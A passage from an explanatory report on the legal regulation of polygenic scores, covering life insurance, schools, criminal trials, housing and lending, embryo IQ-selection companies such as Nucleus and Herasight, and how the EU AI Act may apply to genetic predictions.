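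In early 2024 Australia relied on a moratorium run by the insurance industry. Insurers could use genetic results only for policies above set limits, including A$500,000 for death cover and A$4,000 a month for income protection, and only if evidence showed the test was relevant. The moratorium defined a genetic test as one that examines a person's "chromosomes or DNA", without mentioning disease, so the definition would probably have covered the woman's score. A government consultation on stronger rules drew more than 1,000 submissions, and in September 2024 the government announced it would ban life insurers from using adverse genetic results. New Zealand had no protection in early 2024.

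| Place | Type of rule | Could a life insurer use the risk-tolerance score? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | State law | Probably |
| Massachusetts and New Mexico | State laws | Yes, if the price is actuarially sound |
| UK | Voluntary code | Probably not, but there is no legal penalty |
| Canada | Criminal law | Probably |
| Australia (early 2024) | Industry moratorium | Only for large policies, with evidence of relevance |
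| New Zealand (early 2024) | None | Yes |

### Adverse selection

Insurers' main objection to such bans is adverse selection, which happens when people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance and the insurer cannot charge them more. Suppose 1,000 people each buy $100,000 of life cover for a year, and 900 have a 1% chance of dying while 100 have a 3% chance. The insurer expects 12 deaths and must charge each person $1,200 to break even.

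Now suppose the 100 people at high risk learn this from a genetic test and triple their cover. Expected claims rise from $1.2 million to $1.8 million, and the break-even price of $100,000 of cover rises to $1,500. That cover is worth only $1,000 in expected claims to low-risk customers, so some of them leave. If a third leave, the price rises to $1,667, which may drive away more. Conley warns that this kind of "death spiral" could destroy a market.

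The danger depends on how much customers know that insurers don't. Conley notes that at least 15 million Americans already had access to their genetic data in 2019 and could calculate scores on other websites. In a 2009 study, people who learned that they had a higher genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease said they would be more likely to buy long-term care insurance. The study recorded only stated intentions, but the concern is reasonable because the disease often leads to years of expensive care.

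Before Canada passed its ban, the privacy commissioner asked two statistical experts to model the effect of stopping life and health insurers from using genetic test results. Both found that it would be negligible in the medium term. Yanes and colleagues point out that neither expert modelled polygenic scores, which many more people could have than rare single-gene results. They still expect a small effect because the scores are weaker predictors.

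They also argue that adverse selection matters less with polygenic scores because almost everyone has high scores for some diseases and low scores for others. This is less convincing, because a life insurer cares about the combined risk, and the study of 27 conditions found a difference of 2.6 years even after high and low scores had partly cancelled out. The caps in the British and Australian rules are a better answer because they limit how much insurance people can buy without disclosing certain genetic results, though in the UK this applies only to Huntington's disease.

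For risk tolerance, the argument from adverse selection is very weak. Under the same assumptions as in the pricing example, the 10% of customers with the highest scores would have a death rate about 3% above average. Even if they all tripled their cover, the break-even price would rise by only about 0.5%. They might also buy less insurance than others, because people who like taking risks may see less need for it. Insurers would therefore lose very little from a ban on using personality scores.

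Conley thinks banning insurers from seeing genetic information is the wrong remedy, because customers would still know their own scores. For long-term care, the proposed alternative is to make insurance compulsory, charge everyone the same regardless of risk and subsidise people who cannot afford it. Compulsory cover would prevent a spiral of rising premiums, because low-risk customers could not leave. But it is a much larger reform than a ban on genetic pricing, and it is hard to justify for products like life insurance, which many people without dependants do not need.

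### Evidence of discrimination and fear

Insurers have discriminated against people with rare disease variants. Yanes and colleagues cite well-documented reports of companies that refused cover or raised premiums, even when customers had taken steps to reduce their risk. Nobody has reliable figures for how often this happens. Insurers' data is hard to obtain, so most studies rely on people's own accounts, and customers do not always know why a company turned them down. Charges filed under GINA cannot provide these figures because the law does not cover life insurance.

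Fear of discrimination is easier to document. Yanes and colleagues report that it deters some people from genetic testing in medical care and research, and that early evidence suggests the same for polygenic scores. Park and colleagues cite studies suggesting that American doctors worry more about the scores' poor accuracy in some ancestry groups than about discrimination at work. The BioNews article argues that fear of insurers probably deters people most in groups that are already underrepresented in genetic datasets. If so, the fear also helps keep the scores inaccurate for those groups.

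Areheart and Roberts, who defend GINA, concede that it may not have calmed people's anxieties about medical testing. This may be partly because a doctor who explains the law accurately has to tell patients that it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Someone who has not yet taken a test can buy a policy first, but the woman who took an ancestry test in 2015 no longer has that choice.

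## Schools, courts, housing and credit

GINA does not stop schools, criminal courts, landlords or lenders from using genetic information. Schools and courts have already used it, but the documented cases concern single genes, not polygenic scores. A California school district moved a pupil because of a genetic test, and defendants in the United States and Italy have offered evidence about a gene linked to aggression. Callier and Prince describe hypothetical cases in which a school sorts pupils by polygenic score and a defendant cites one in court. The use of scores by landlords and lenders is also hypothetical.

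### A pupil moved because of a genetic test

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs. People with it can carry bacteria that are dangerous to others with the disease, so doctors advise them to keep apart. In July 2012 James and Jennifer Chadam enrolled their son in a middle school near their home in Palo Alto. He had genetic markers for cystic fibrosis but had never had the disease.

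The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* describes what the boy's parents alleged happened next. In September a teacher told the parents of two siblings with cystic fibrosis that the boy had it too. A doctor then wrote to the district recommending that it remove him. The boy's doctor, who had seen him for five years, wrote that he did not have the disease and posed no risk to the siblings. The district still decided to send him to a school about 3.5 miles from his home. Staff took him out of class in front of the other pupils and told him it was his last day. He missed about two weeks of school before the district settled his parents' first lawsuit and let him return.

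The parents then sued for damages in federal court under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and a similar law for organizations that receive federal money. The trial judge dismissed the case. KQED's *Alleged Genetic Discrimination at California School Strikes a Nerve* reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and others did not expect courts to apply the ADA to genetic discrimination.

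In *Chadam v. Palo Alto Unified School District* (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived both disability claims. The ADA protects people perceived as disabled, and the parents had alleged that the district believed their son had cystic fibrosis. The trial judge had accepted that the district could reasonably see him as a danger to the siblings. The appeals court disagreed, because the law requires an individual assessment based on medical evidence. According to the complaint, the district had relied on two doctors who had never met the boy.

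The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. The judges decided only that the complaint was good enough to proceed, so Callier and Prince overstate the result when they write that the court found that the ADA applied. The two sides settled before trial, for $150,000 according to *Attempt fails to keep school district settlement secret* (Levitsky), and the trial judge then closed the case (Wilken, 2018, *Chadam et al v. Palo Alto Unified School District*).

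### Why a low education score is different

The Chadams' claim survived because the district had allegedly mistaken a genetic marker for a disease. If a school instead put a girl in a lower set because she had a low genetic score for schooling, it would be judging only that she was likely to do less well than other pupils, not that she was ill.

A disability under the ADA must involve a physical or mental impairment, and Callier and Prince doubt that a low education score qualifies. A dyslexia score would fit the definition better, because a school that acted on it might regard the girl as dyslexic. But if the school thought only that she might have reading problems later, she would face the same difficulty under the ADA as workers whose employers fear a future illness.

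No other federal law directly protects pupils from genetic discrimination, and Wood (2018) finds in *Genetic Information Discrimination in Public Schools* that most states do not protect them either. West Virginia forbids schools to collect pupils' genetic information but does not regulate what schools may do with genetic information they receive by accident. Utah lets schools collect some biometric data, which Wood thinks could include DNA.

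California's genetic discrimination law of 2011, known as CalGINA, probably protects the girl. It bans discrimination in any programme that receives money from the state. State regulations count education as a programme and apply the ban to school districts that regularly employ at least five people and receive more than $10,000 a year. Wood found that even the smallest district in California has enough staff. CalGINA also copies GINA's definition of genetic information, which includes information about any of a person's genetic tests, not only tests for disease, so a schooling score should count. However, the Chadams did not rely on CalGINA in their federal case, so the courts never decided whether it covered their son.

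Wood wants an exception for pupils who pose an imminent threat to others. That exception would let a school separate children who really have cystic fibrosis, but it would not justify placing pupils by predicted ability.

### Genetically informed teaching

Some researchers want schools to use genetic scores. In *G is for Genes* (2013), Kathryn Asbury and Robert Plomin proposed fitting teaching to each child's genetic profile, an approach often called precision education. In *The new genetics of intelligence* (2018), Plomin and Sophie von Stumm added that researchers can calculate a genetic score at birth, whereas tests of very young children predict later ability poorly. A school could therefore offer extra help before a child fell behind.

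The evidence is against using genetic data to personalise education for pupils who already have marks. Morris, Davies and Davey Smith tested the idea in *Can education be personalised using pupils' genetic data?* (2020), using a British study that linked children's DNA to their school records. Family background predicted achievement better than the polygenic score did, and the score did not accurately predict later achievement once they accounted for earlier achievement. They used an older score than the one based on data from 3 million people, but the improvement since then is too small to change the result much.

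A rough calculation shows why DNA adds so little to predictions based on marks. The genetic score for schooling by Okbay and colleagues explains about 12% of the variance in younger Americans' school grades, a correlation of 0.35. If pupils' earlier marks have a correlation of 0.7 with their later marks and 0.3 with the genetic score, the earlier marks alone would explain 49% of the variance in later marks. Adding the score would raise this only to about 51%, because the earlier marks already reflect most of what the DNA predicts.

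The case for using DNA is stronger for children who have not started school, because they have no marks, but a school can ask about their parents' education and jobs. Von Stumm, Plomin and colleagues followed almost 5,000 British children in *Predicting educational achievement from genomic measures and socioeconomic status* (2020). At age 16, the genetic score explained 14% of the variance in achievement and family socioeconomic status explained 23%. The two predictors overlap, though the score adds some information because it can distinguish between siblings from the same home. A school that wanted to find children at risk would do better to start with questions about their parents.

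Even an accurate score would not help a teacher decide what to do. Fitting lessons to a child's genes makes sense only if children with low scores learn more from a different kind of teaching, and studies of prediction do not test this. Callier and Prince point out that schools have limited money and could spend it on pupils with high scores as easily as on those with low ones. Teachers who expect little of a child may also teach that child less, which would make the prediction come true.

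### Using scores to study schools

The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden argues in *The Genetic Lottery* (2021) that researchers should use genetic scores to study how schools and other institutions treat people, not to decide how to treat an individual child.

*Genetic associations with mathematics tracking and persistence in secondary school* (Harden, Domingue and colleagues, 2020) combined DNA and school records from more than 3,000 American pupils. American high schools teach mathematics as a sequence of courses, and pupils who drop out early find it hard to return. Pupils with low genetic scores were less likely to drop out of mathematics if they attended a school with better-off families. Most pupils in the top 2% of genetic scores still did not reach the most advanced classes. Both results suggest that schools could get more pupils through the sequence.

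The evidence on earlier marks is a weaker objection to this kind of research, because the research compares schools and no teacher needs to see a child's score. Researchers could make a similar comparison much more cheaply with test results from the start of high school. DNA has the advantage that schools cannot change it, whereas a test at 14 already reflects the quality of primary school teaching.

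But part of the scores' accuracy comes from family background, so they are not a clean measure of a child's own potential. A school where pupils with low scores drop out may just be serving children from poor homes badly, and researchers could discover that without DNA. The study also included only pupils of European ancestry. The scores are much less accurate for Black Americans, so researchers cannot yet use the method to learn much about how schools treat Black pupils.

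### The MAOA gene in criminal trials

The MAOA gene carries the instructions for an enzyme that helps break down chemical messengers in the brain. In 1993 researchers described a Dutch family in which some men completely lacked the enzyme and were impulsively aggressive, a condition now called Brunner syndrome. In 2002 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues studied a version of the gene that produces low levels of the enzyme, and found that maltreated boys who had it were more likely to become antisocial. Journalists nicknamed this version the "warrior gene".

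Evidence of a genetic tendency to violence can help either side in a criminal case. A defence lawyer can argue that the tendency makes a man less to blame, while a prosecutor can reply that it makes him more dangerous, because he will still have the gene when he leaves prison. Callier and Prince cite an analysis of American cases by the legal scholar Nita Farahany, which found that some judges gave lighter sentences because of a defendant's alleged genetic predisposition and others gave heavier ones. In 2009 an Italian appeal court took a year off a murderer's sentence after hearing evidence about MAOA and other genes.

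The fullest American ruling on the MAOA gene came from New Mexico. In October 2012 Anthony Yepez killed George Ortiz, with whom he lived, during an argument. Prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder, which requires a deliberate intention to kill rather than a rash impulse. Yepez's lawyers wanted experts to testify that childhood abuse and a low-activity version of the gene had predisposed him to impulsive violence. The trial judge refused to allow it, and the jury convicted him of second-degree murder, which does not require deliberation.

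An appeal court thought the jury should have heard the experts, although it upheld the conviction. The state's Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Justice Nakamura (2021), in *State of New Mexico v. Anthony Blas Yepez*, gave several reasons:

- The studies of low-activity MAOA had found more antisocial behaviour in general, not more impulsive violence. The finding about impulsive aggression came from the Dutch family, and nobody had shown that Yepez lacked the enzyme completely.
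- The gene's effect was small, and abuse, poverty, drink and many other things also affect violence. One expert could not give the share of men with the low-activity gene who become violent.
- The experts had not diagnosed Yepez with any condition that causes impulsive aggression. One of them seemed to treat the killing itself as the evidence that Yepez was impulsive, which is circular.

### Why the ruling leaves room for better scores

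The court held that mere genetic susceptibility to a mental condition is not relevant to deliberate intent. But it limited this holding to cases without evidence that the susceptibility is "so well understood and has such strong predictive value" that clinicians have validated it as an indicator of the condition. Callier and Prince conclude that a defendant could make the argument again with better scientific evidence.

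Polygenic scores for behaviour are a long way from meeting that standard. Nakamura mentions a rule of thumb that a psychological test should correlate at least 0.4 with what it is meant to predict. The best scores for schooling almost reach this, at about 0.39, but most scores for other social traits have correlations below 0.17. If a score for aggression is typical of these, it would fall far short.

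Higher accuracy might not be enough either. Nakamura also wrote that the question is whether a defendant has a trait, not whether he is at risk of developing it. On that reasoning, a psychiatrist's diagnosis would always be better evidence than a genetic score, however accurate the score became. The court could have excluded all genetic predictions of intent on this basis but chose a narrower rule. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, calls this a missed opportunity.

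The ruling binds only courts in New Mexico, and it does not settle what a judge may consider when sentencing someone. Sentencing judges can usually hear a wider range of evidence than juries, and a prosecutor could offer a high score for aggression as a sign that someone will reoffend. Nakamura quotes European geneticists who warned against labelling people in this way. In the EU, the AI Act restricts some predictions of crime.

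### Landlords and lenders

A landlord might want to predict which applicants will fall behind with the rent, and a bank might want to predict which borrowers will take risks with money. The federal laws against discrimination in housing and credit cover characteristics such as race, religion and sex, but neither mentions genetic information. Federal credit reporting law generally stops lenders from using medical information to decide who can borrow. That rule would probably cover a genetic score for heart disease, but not one for risk tolerance.

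CalGINA fills most of this gap in California. The act that created it, the California Legislature's *Discrimination* (2011), called GINA's protection "incomplete for Californians". It also cited the state's history of eugenics. Nearly a third of the 64,000 people sterilised under American eugenic laws were in California.

The California Government Code's *Section 12955* (2024) forbids landlords to ask applicants about their genetic information, or to reject or evict people because of it. It also bars mortgage lenders from using this information to set the terms of a loan. These rules also protect people whom a landlord or lender wrongly believes to have a genetic characteristic. Housing law doesn't cover car loans or credit cards, but CalGINA also added genetic information to a civil rights law that covers "all business establishments of every kind", so a bank that turned down a credit card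 application because of a DNA score would probably break that law.

New Mexico acted earlier. Since July 2005, the New Mexico Legislature's *An Act Relating to Genetic Information* has made it unlawful to use genetic information in "housing or lending decisions". The ban covers all lending, not just mortgages, and was still in place in January 2024, according to New Mexico Statutes' *Genetic discrimination prohibited*. The state defines genetic information as information about a person's genetic makeup, which includes a genetic score for risk tolerance. The ban also covers "public accommodations and services", so it might protect pupils in public schools, although it does not name them. People can sue and recover up to $5,000 on top of their financial losses, according to *Penalties-N.M. Stat. Ann. § 24-21-6*, a summary of the law as of 2015.

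Most other states have focused on insurers and employers. Wood counted 35 states that banned genetic discrimination in both health insurance and employment, and 13 more that banned it only in health insurance. These laws do not protect tenants or borrowers. A landlord in a state with no wider protection could probably reject an applicant because of a polygenic score, as long as this was not a cover for discrimination by race or another protected characteristic.

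Landlords and lenders have little reason to want genetic scores at present. DNA predicts income very weakly, while a payslip shows what an applicant earns and a credit history shows how they have handled debt. A score would add the most information about people without such records, such as young adults and recent immigrants. But many immigrants have ancestry from outside Europe, and the scores are least accurate for them.

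## Consumer tests and embryo selection

Private customers are buying genetic scores for behaviour, though landlords and lenders do not seem to be doing so yet. Some customers want to learn about themselves, and others want help choosing which embryo to implant.

### What companies sell

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, began in 2021 by estimating adults' risk of disease. It later added products that it claims can tell customers how their DNA relates to other things, including their IQ, according to Bort (2025), in *Genetics testing startup Nucleus Genomics criticized for its embryo product*. An adult learns little from an IQ score based on DNA, because adults can take an IQ test. Couples having IVF have more reason to buy such a score, because an embryo can't be tested that way.

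In June 2025 Nucleus launched Nucleus Embryo, which compares up to 20 embryos. Nucleus says it can now screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, hair and eye colour, and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF (Komando, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, 2026). Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby".

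*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) describes a rival company, Herasight, which in autumn 2025 announced what it called the world's most powerful genetic predictor of cognitive ability. One of Herasight's scientists claimed that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points.

To score an embryo, a clinic removes a few of its cells about five days after fertilisation, and a laboratory copies and reads their DNA. The result has gaps because the cells contain so little DNA. A company can fill most of them by comparing the embryo's DNA with its parents' DNA, since almost every stretch matches a stretch in one parent. The company then adds up the weighted variants, as it would for an adult.

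Many clinics already take these cells to check for missing or extra chromosomes. Nucleus's launch partner, Genomic Prediction, had tested embryos for more than 120,000 couples, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), and any IVF patient could upload existing embryo data to Nucleus. Genomic Prediction's customers can therefore get IQ scores from Nucleus that Genomic Prediction does not sell.

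### How many IQ points selection could add

The expected gain depends on how well the score predicts IQ, how much the embryos' scores differ, and how many embryos there are. Psychologists scale IQ so that its standard deviation is 15 points. If the score correlates with IQ at 0.4, a person one standard deviation above average on the score is expected to have an IQ 6 points above average (0.4 × 15).

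Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. About half of the population's variance in scores is found among siblings, so the standard deviation of their predicted IQs is 6 × √0.5, or about 4.2 points. The highest of five random values from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For the top-ranked of five embryos, the expected gain over an average one is therefore:

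gain = 1.16 × 0.4 × 15 × √0.5 ≈ 4.9 points

The lowest-ranked embryo is expected to be 4.9 points below average, so the gap between highest and lowest is about 10 points. With ten embryos, 1.54 replaces 1.16 in the formula, and the gap grows to about 13 points.

In September 2026 Nucleus presented new models, called Vitruvian, that use about 7 million variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company expects an average gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-ranked of ten embryos, and 10.8 points for five. Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from UK Biobank, also the source of Heliospect's data. It reported that its model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability. An R² of 0.19 is a correlation of about 0.44, which gives almost exactly the company's figures when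 put into the formula.

The arithmetic is correct, but the headline figure measures the gain over the worst embryo, when a couple choosing without the score would get an average one. By Nucleus's own method, the expected gain over an average embryo is 7.2 points, half the advertised gap.

Nucleus's correlation of 0.44 may also be too high, because scores usually lose accuracy within families. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, the paper behind Herasight's score, reports a correlation of 0.406 with reasoning scores in UK Biobank. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the effect was smaller, at 0.355. UK Biobank's reasoning test takes only two minutes, so its results are noisy, and correcting for this raised the sibling figure to 0.456. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability rather than the result of one short test,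 but it relies on an estimate of how noisy the test is. Nucleus may have made a similar correction, because its 0.44 is close to the corrected figure.

The table gives the expected gains for several correlations. The last two rows start from 0.4 and apply the losses of 18% and 48% that earlier studies found when they compared siblings.

| Correlation used | Five embryos: top over average | Five embryos: top over lowest | Ten embryos: top over average | Ten embryos: top over lowest |
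|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (Nucleus) | 5.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.40 (no loss within families) | 4.9 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| 0.355 (Herasight's siblings, uncorrected) | 4.4 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.33 (18% loss) | 4.1 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.21 (48% loss) | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

Komando mentions an outside analysis that put the gain over an average embryo closer to 5 points, which fits the middle of the table. Herasight's "up to 9 points" is what the formula gives at the corrected correlation of 0.456 for the best of about 20 embryos, which is more than most couples have.

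These are averages, and any one child could turn out very differently. If the variance in siblings' actual IQs is also half that of strangers', a child from the top-ranked of five embryos would be about 5 points above the average for those embryos, give or take about 10. The top-ranked embryo would have the highest adult IQ of the five only about 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Nobody has yet followed children born after this kind of selection to see whether the gains appear.

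### What IVF leaves to choose from

Most IVF patients don't have ten embryos. With two, the expected gain at a correlation of 0.4 is only 2.4 points. Porneso puts the minimum at five and thinks embryo selection suits people who can produce ten or more, which makes it a poor fit for infertile couples. Porneso's claim that ranking fails with fewer than five embryos is too strong, because the gain shrinks gradually. But the couples who would gain most are fertile ones who go through IVF only to select embryos.

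The top-ranked embryo may also fail to implant, or the pregnancy may end in miscarriage. The independent writer Gwern modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing the best of ten embryos gave a gain of about 3 points in theory, but the expected gain for real patients was only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. A score with a correlation of 0.4 would roughly double those expected gains, to between 0.9 and 1.5 points. This is probably a better guide for an ordinary patient than any figure in the table.

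### Why the FDA does not review the scores

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include tests meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A prediction of IQ does none of these, so a company can sell one without first showing the agency that it works. According to TBPN Digest, Nucleus keeps its embryo service outside the FDA's definition of a device by presenting trait results as non-diagnostic and never recommending which embryo to implant.

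Callier and Prince explain that regulators have paid little attention to non-medical genetic tests partly because the tests seemed harmless. That reasoning makes sense for a test that tells an adult why coriander tastes of soap, but much less for a score that a couple uses to decide which embryo to discard.

Disease scores for embryos have not gone through FDA review either. For decades the agency mostly chose not to enforce its device rules against tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. It issued a rule to change this in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down the following year.

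### Misleading advertisements

No regulator checks the scores before sale, so customers depend on rules against misleading advertising. On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry runs to police itself, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The ruling also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

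The arithmetic supports the NAD's position on IQ. Even at the correlation of 0.44 that Nucleus reports, the embryo it ranks first out of five would have the highest IQ less than 40% of the time.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) cannot fine companies, but it can refer those that ignore its advice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Advertising Claims Made by Ava Science* (2020) describes one such referral, involving the maker of an ovulation bracelet. The FTC can act against an advertisement that misleads customers even if every statement in it is true. A 14-point gap between the best and worst embryos could mislead couples in this way if they take it for the gain they would get.

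The FTC would find it easier to stop such an advertisement than to get customers their money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's main power to seek injunctions does not let it obtain refunds. The agency can also bring a case before its own administrative judge, but that route has become riskier. *The Ad Standard* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simpson Thacher, reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an FTC false-advertising order issued through this process.

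Customers could sue, and the law firm Migliaccio & Rathod says it is investigating Nucleus and another embryo-testing company, Orchid, for allegedly overstating how accurate their scores are. But a federal judge in Colorado recently dismissed a proposed class action over the marketing of a different kind of embryo test because none of the patients claimed that their own test had been wrong, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*. Parents who bought an IQ ranking could hardly ever claim this, because they would wait many years to learn their child's adult IQ and would never learn what the other embryos would have scored.

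### What professional bodies advise

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main body for American fertility doctors, opposes offering polygenic embryo screening to patients at present. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) calls it "a nascent and unproven technology" and would allow it only in research supervised by an ethics board. The American College of Medical Genetics and the European societies for human genetics and for reproduction have called its use premature.

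In one of ASRM's examples, parents of European ancestry who choose the lowest-risk embryo could cut their child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%. But only 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the child's risk would fall by just 0.12 percentage points. A couple who heard only the 35% figure would probably overestimate the benefit.

ASRM says that doctors should not use the tests to select for traits such as intelligence and height. It considers such selection outside reproductive medicine, so its document does not discuss it. This is a clear instruction to doctors, but it leaves patients without an assessment of the claims they are most likely to see in subway advertisements. Professional advice also has limited effect when couples can upload their files directly to a company.

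### British rules and the route around them

UK law lets clinics test embryos only for certain purposes, mainly to avoid a serious inherited illness and to find chromosome faults that would prevent a live birth. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses the clinics, approves inherited conditions one at a time and publishes the list. IQ is not on it, and clinics may not use polygenic scores to choose embryos, even to avoid disease. By contrast, an American company can sell any prediction the law does not forbid.

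The Guardian has reported that couples get around the British rules by using data protection law to request the raw DNA data from embryo tests their clinic did for a permitted reason. They then send the data to Herasight in the United States, which ranks the embryos. An embryo has no data rights, but almost all of its DNA comes from its parents, so they have a plausible claim to the data.

The couple then returns to a British clinic with the ranking. A clinic that chose an embryo for its predicted IQ would probably break the rules. But if several embryos look equally healthy, the parents could ask for a particular one without giving a reason, and nobody could easily prove why they wanted it.

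In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) observes that technology now provides more information about embryos than is clinically useful, and asks where to draw the line. Britain regulates the clinic's decision, which worked well when only the clinic had the information, but patients can now obtain the raw data. Parliament could close this gap by letting clinics withhold the data, but patients sometimes need it for good medical reasons, such as a second opinion.

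### What Americans would choose

Laws and professional guidelines on embryo testing usually separate disease from other traits, but many people do not seem to make that distinction when they have to choose. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which 1,467 Americans picked between two embryos. Asked in general terms, participants favoured screening for disease over screening for traits such as intelligence, though 61% were willing to screen for non-medical traits. When they had to pick an embryo, however, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

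The wording may explain part of this, because the study presented low IQ as a risk, which makes it sound like an illness. People might be less willing to pay for a few points above the average. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to go through IVF or spend $6,000. Still, the result suggests that demand for these services could grow well beyond today's customers, and that a ban limited to non-medical traits might be less popular than general opinion polls suggest.

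### The case for parental choice

In its launch announcement, Nucleus described its service as "a new level of choice" for parents. The case for letting parents choose is fairly strong. IVF often produces more embryos than a couple will use, so someone has to pick one, and the company does not alter the embryos' DNA. Parents already try to give their children advantages through schools and tutors, and people who need an egg donor may look at her height and university grades. The child is not worse off, since a different choice would have produced a different child.

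Fechtel replies that the option changes what people expect of every parent. Once a couple can pay to rank their embryos, declining can feel like neglect, and Nucleus's advertisements seem designed to encourage that feeling. According to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*, the company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, has defended the word "best" as mainly about reducing disease risk, but that is hard to reconcile with the phrase "Have a smarter baby".

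Critics also compare the companies with the eugenics movement, and the behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls them "new eugenics companies". The comparison is fair in that both aim for children with supposedly better genes, but it leaves out the state coercion that made the sterilisation laws so terrible.

ASRM makes a narrower objection, that patients can choose freely only if the information they receive is accurate and meaningful. This objection is hard to answer while companies advertise the gap between the best and worst embryos. But it is a better argument for stricter rules on what companies tell customers than for a ban.

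### Errors, linked traits and inequality

Sibling studies indicate that the scores predict intelligence to some extent, at least in people of European ancestry, which contradicts critics who say they do not work at all. Merchant, a scholar at the University of California, Davis, said in the university magazine's article on the history of eugenics that the evidence so far suggests the scores do not work. A more careful objection is that the scores are weak, weaker still for other ancestries, and based on data from adults who grew up decades before children born from the tested embryos will.

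Even a weak score is better than picking at random if a couple already has several equally healthy embryos and the price does not matter to them. But it is not better if it leads them to go through another round of IVF, with its medical risks, or to pass over an embryo with a better chance of implanting. They would then be accepting a definite disadvantage for a gain of a few points that might not appear.

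Selecting for one trait can also change others, because many genetic variants affect several traits (pleiotropy). An embryo with a high score for intelligence might therefore have a higher risk of some illness, though some of these links may be helpful. Companies can answer that they also score many diseases, which lets parents see the trade-offs, but only for traits that researchers have measured and the company has chosen to report.

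Selecting on more traits also reduces the expected gain on each one. If a couple gives equal weight to two unrelated scores, the expected gain on each is divided by √2, so the 4.9 IQ points from five embryos become 3.5. With ten equally weighted, unrelated scores, the gain would be about 1.5 points, so a couple who used every score in their embryo report would get very little extra IQ.

One objection is that embryo selection would increase inequality, because only people with money can buy it. ASRM notes that insurance does not cover polygenic screening and that the scores work less well for groups missing from the data. Rich white couples would therefore benefit most. The usual reply is that prices fall and that governments could subsidise the tests, as some already do for IVF. However, cheaper tests would still work less well for those groups, and a public subsidy would mean the state was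 encouraging people to choose children by predicted intelligence.

For now, embryo selection has little effect on society. About 2% of American babies are born through IVF. If selection added 5 points to each of them, the national average would rise by only 0.1 points. The effect would be larger if fertile couples began to use IVF for selection, or if rich families did so for several generations.

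The child has interests of their own. ASRM warns that parents might treat a child according to the score, and that a younger sibling from a lower-ranked embryo might seem less healthy from birth. The company may still hold a behavioural prediction about the child in adulthood, though the child never agreed to it. GINA covers the genetic information of embryos that a worker or their relative legally holds during fertility treatment, so an employer may not ask a mother for her embryos' scores. It would not stop a school or life insurer from asking for the child's scores later.

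## Laws on AI and automated decisions

Genetic discrimination laws often leave out schools, landlords, lenders and life insurers. General laws on AI cover some decisions by these groups, whatever data the decisions use. The broadest is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for a longer list of "high-risk" uses and leaves most others unrestricted. It also covers companies based elsewhere if the results of their AI systems are used in the EU.

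### Whether a polygenic score is AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. A neural network that predicts exam results from DNA clearly qualifies, but a polygenic score is harder to classify. Software learns the score's weights from data, which suggests that the score qualifies, but calculating a new person's score takes only multiplication and addition. The European Commission's 2025 guidance on the definition excludes some simple statistical methods, so an insurer could argue that its score for risk tolerance falls outside the Act.

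Insurers could say the same about many of their ordinary pricing formulas. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary of European actuaries' views, Hadjistyllis (2026) expects the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to determine whether the Act covers life and health insurance pricing models.

The argument is weaker when the score is part of a larger system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. Recruitment software that combined a polygenic score with an AI analysis of CVs would therefore probably count as one system.

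### Sorting people by DNA

The Act bans AI systems that use biometric data to work out someone's race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, or religious, philosophical or political beliefs. It defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Its examples are facial images and fingerprints, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) state that biometric categorisation "may also be based on DNA". The 2026 draft repeats this.

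Neither document binds the courts, and a judge might object that the GDPR treats genetic and biometric data as separate categories. But the AI Act's definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's. It does not require that the data can identify someone, so it would not matter that thousands of people share the same polygenic score.

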